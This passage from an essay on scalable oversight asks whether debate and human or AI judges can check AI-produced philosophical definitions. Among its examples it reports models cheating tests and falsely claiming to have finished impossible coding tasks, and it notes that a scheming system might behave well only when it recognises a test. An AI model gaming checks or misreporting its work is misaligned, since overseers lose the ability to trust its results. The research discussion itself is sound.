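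Noisy verdicts are easier to handle than contested ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a person who sometimes makes mistakes, based on two rates that each user has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A lab could estimate both rates for arithmetic, but estimating how often people misjudge magicians requires first deciding which verdict is correct.

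### Experiments with debate

Debate seems to help most when the debaters can show the judge something she hasn't seen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate can work better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, because the debaters bring out the relevant passages. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. The magician case is more like a logic problem, since the judge has all the facts from the start.

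Debate can also change the minds of people who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people corrected their answers to questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, while the AI judges didn't. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. After a debate, the human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time and AI judges that imitated people like them were right 78.5 per cent, perhaps partly because the models knew more about COVID-19.

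These claims all have known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions instead and found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believed. This helps a Judge of definitions only if the model's beliefs about the concept are better than hers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that its results may not carry over to value judgements or to tasks where it is unclear what counts as correct. It also points out that, even in mathematics, a judge who spots a flaw in an argument still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem herself to find out. Similarly, a bad argument for a definition doesn't show that the definition is bad.

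### Disputes with no last round

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, doubts that debate can settle every philosophical question. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compares mathematics to NP because a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, by contrast, people keep adding arguments and counterarguments, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every question.

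The debates in PSPACE have no fixed number of rounds either, because longer questions need longer debates. But you can work out the number in advance, such as 100 challenges for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, which nobody can do for the question "What is deception?"

Dai also compares philosophy to a machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its output any number of times. It has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last output is correct, but an observer can't tell whether another revision is coming. A philosopher who in 1960 accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief was in roughly the same position as that observer. The comparison doesn't prove that philosophical disputes are endless, because a question with a short answer that is very hard to find would look the same for a few centuries.

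Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- proposing new ideas and arguments
- evaluating the existing ones
- changing how one does both, in response to past ideas and arguments

Reading Gettier changes both which definitions of knowledge a philosopher proposes and how they check new ones. They now also check whether a definition counts beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. NP includes both proposing and checking, but its checker never changes, which does no harm in Sudoku.

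Training an AI system to imitate how people evaluate arguments today, and then searching for the arguments it scores highest, may do harm. Dai gives this approach some chance of working, but worries that it leaves out how people come up with ideas and how their thinking changes. There is little data on the first, and the second happens where nobody can record it. One reader suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agree. Dai replied that they could all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody has thought to test.

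In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with drawing. Bad philosophy is harder to recognise than a badly drawn hand. Image generators were notorious at the time for giving people six fingers, but anyone can see that mistake, so developers could easily tell whether they were making progress, and the hands have since become much better.

A commenter objected that economic policies can also look good without being good, so philosophy doesn't need special attention. Dai answered that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. That is a reason to worry more about mistakes in philosophy, but it doesn't rebut the commenter's main point that the difficulty isn't unique to philosophy.

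### Choosing the best of 100 attempts

A Judge who passes only 5 per cent of bad definitions may sound fairly reliable. But if a Proposer makes 100 independent bad attempts, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

The same thing happens without any dishonesty. Suppose one attempt in 100 is good and the Judge always passes good ones. From each 100 attempts she will pass on average one good definition and about five bad ones, so only about 17 per cent of the definitions she passes are good.

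If her errors come only from sampling too few cases, she can fix the problem by sampling a few hundred more for each definition. To bring the risk over 100 attempts back down to 5 per cent, she has to pass only about 1 in 1,950 bad definitions. In the sampling test, that takes about 760 fresh random cases for each definition instead of 300.

More cases don't help if the 5 per cent consists of definitions with a kind of flaw that she never notices.

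Bowkis and colleagues point out that the attempts may not be independent, because copies of an AI system share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If the 100 attempts are ten ideas, each worded ten ways, and the wording makes no difference to the Judge, the probability that a bad one passes falls to about 40 per cent. But when one wording of a bad idea passes, the other nine pass too, and a Judge who thinks the ten attempts are independent will mistake a single repeated error for strong agreement.

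Training makes selection more powerful, because the Proposer learns from each verdict. Suppose that an untrained Proposer's 1,000 definitions include 500 good ones, 475 with flaws that the Judge sees and 25 with flaws that she misses. She passes 525 definitions, and 95 per cent of those are good. Now suppose that training leaves no flaws that she can see, so she passes all 1,000. If the Proposer has replaced the 475 visibly flawed definitions with good ones, 97.5 per cent of what she passes will be good. If it has replaced only half of them and hidden the flaws in the rest, only about 74 per cent will be.

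Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect training on human approval to concentrate errors where reviewers miss them. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike people's, or use arguments that people can't follow. Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think training applies this pressure much more strongly.

They also cite evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. A request for a short and exact definition of knowledge may also be impossible to meet, if Williamson is right that there isn't one. The Judge should therefore let the Proposer answer that it has found no good definition, and sometimes reward it for saying so.

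### Evidence about the Proposer

A Judge who can't tell whether a definition is good may still be able to find out whether its source is reliable. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. You could judge a textbook on string theory by reading it, or by finding out who wrote it and how. In practice people do both. He points out that researchers reading a colleague's work usually have good evidence that she was trying to get things right, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system.

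For an AI system, evaluating the process means predicting how it will behave where people can't check its answers. The evidence can come from its behaviour where they can check, and from studying its internal workings. If a system recovered the hidden rule for 95 out of 100 invented words like "tavel", that would be a good reason to take its definitions seriously. But every invented word has a rule, so the test wouldn't show what the system does with an ordinary word that has none. A scheming system could also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

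Carlsmith explains why this kind of research is hard to evaluate by comparing three ways of judging work. In some fields, people check whether a number goes up, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary science, they have to interpret results, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In philosophy and futurism, they think and argue about a question but never get to see the answer. He takes the persistent disagreement about these subjects as a sign that this is a fairly weak way to evaluate research.

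He still has several reasons for hope. The first AI researchers only need to match the best human experts, so people don't yet have to judge work far above their level. Companies want AI systems to do well at many other jobs that are hard to evaluate, so they will pay to improve evaluation. Conceptual questions sometimes become testable, as some early ideas about deceptive AI systems have. If AI systems take over experimental research first, as he proposes, they could run huge numbers of studies on debate, how training carries over to new tasks, and reading a model's internal workings.

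Automated research could also shorten the wait for evidence that a definition is fruitful. Copies of one AI system are equally skilled, unlike two groups of human researchers, and they could do years of reasoning in much less time. A Judge could give one definition to 1,000 copies and a rival to another 1,000, and then compare the theorems they prove or the puzzles they solve, though someone would have to judge which results mattered. This would work best where progress comes from reasoning. It would work less well in astronomy, where copies reasoning in 2006 would still have had to wait until 2015 for the pictures of Pluto.

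### Recognising better philosophy than one's own

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog defends a version of the claim that checking is easier than doing. The argument is that people can recognise that the philosopher Derek Parfit was very good at philosophy even if they couldn't match him. On this view, human philosophers could evaluate AI systems slightly better than themselves, those systems could evaluate slightly better ones, and so on. The graders would reward skill in reasoning rather than agreement with their own views.

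A commenter asked why anyone should believe that people recognise good philosophy better than they produce it, since this was "not at all obvious". The Parfit example supports only part of what the ladder depends on. Readers can see that Parfit draws careful distinctions and answers objections, but many who admire him reject his conclusions. If a Judge can recognise a skilful definition but not a correct one, the ladder will produce increasingly skilful definitions that may be no more correct. Bentham's Bulldog allows for this, noting that the ideal follower of Kant might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian.

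Errors could also build up. If each of ten steps on the ladder has an independent 5 per cent chance of an undetected error, the chance of reaching the top without one is about 60 per cent.

The post calls another plan more promising and credits it to Carl Shulman. Developers would train AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving different weights to simplicity and fit to the data. They would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask those systems the philosophical questions. This suggests a way to decide how much misfit a Judge should accept in exchange for a simpler definition, which Williamson's advice about overfitting left open. She could use whatever balance works best in fields where she can check the answers.

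But the best balance depends on how often the data are wrong and how simple the truth is, and both may differ between physics and the concept of deception. A commenter made a similar objection and suggested also asking whether the systems' standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the plan needed supplementing and suggested adding philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. The Judge would then again rely on case verdicts that nearly everyone shares.

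### If philosophy is like the other sciences

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) gives a different reason for optimism. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and advances through many researchers' small contributions. If so, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies could work on small parts of a problem at once. The post's author wants this view to be heard but thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

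One respondent asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its methods so much less well. Logic and set theory describe mathematical reasoning fairly well, and we have formal theories of how to learn from observations, but nothing similar exists for philosophy.

Even if Williamson is right, his view helps the Judge of a definition less than it seems to, because the sciences differ greatly in how easily people can check their results. Carlsmith mentions theoretical physicists whose theories make no testable predictions, and economists who often can't run controlled experiments. Philosophy could be as much a science as theoretical physics or economics and still be among the hardest to check.
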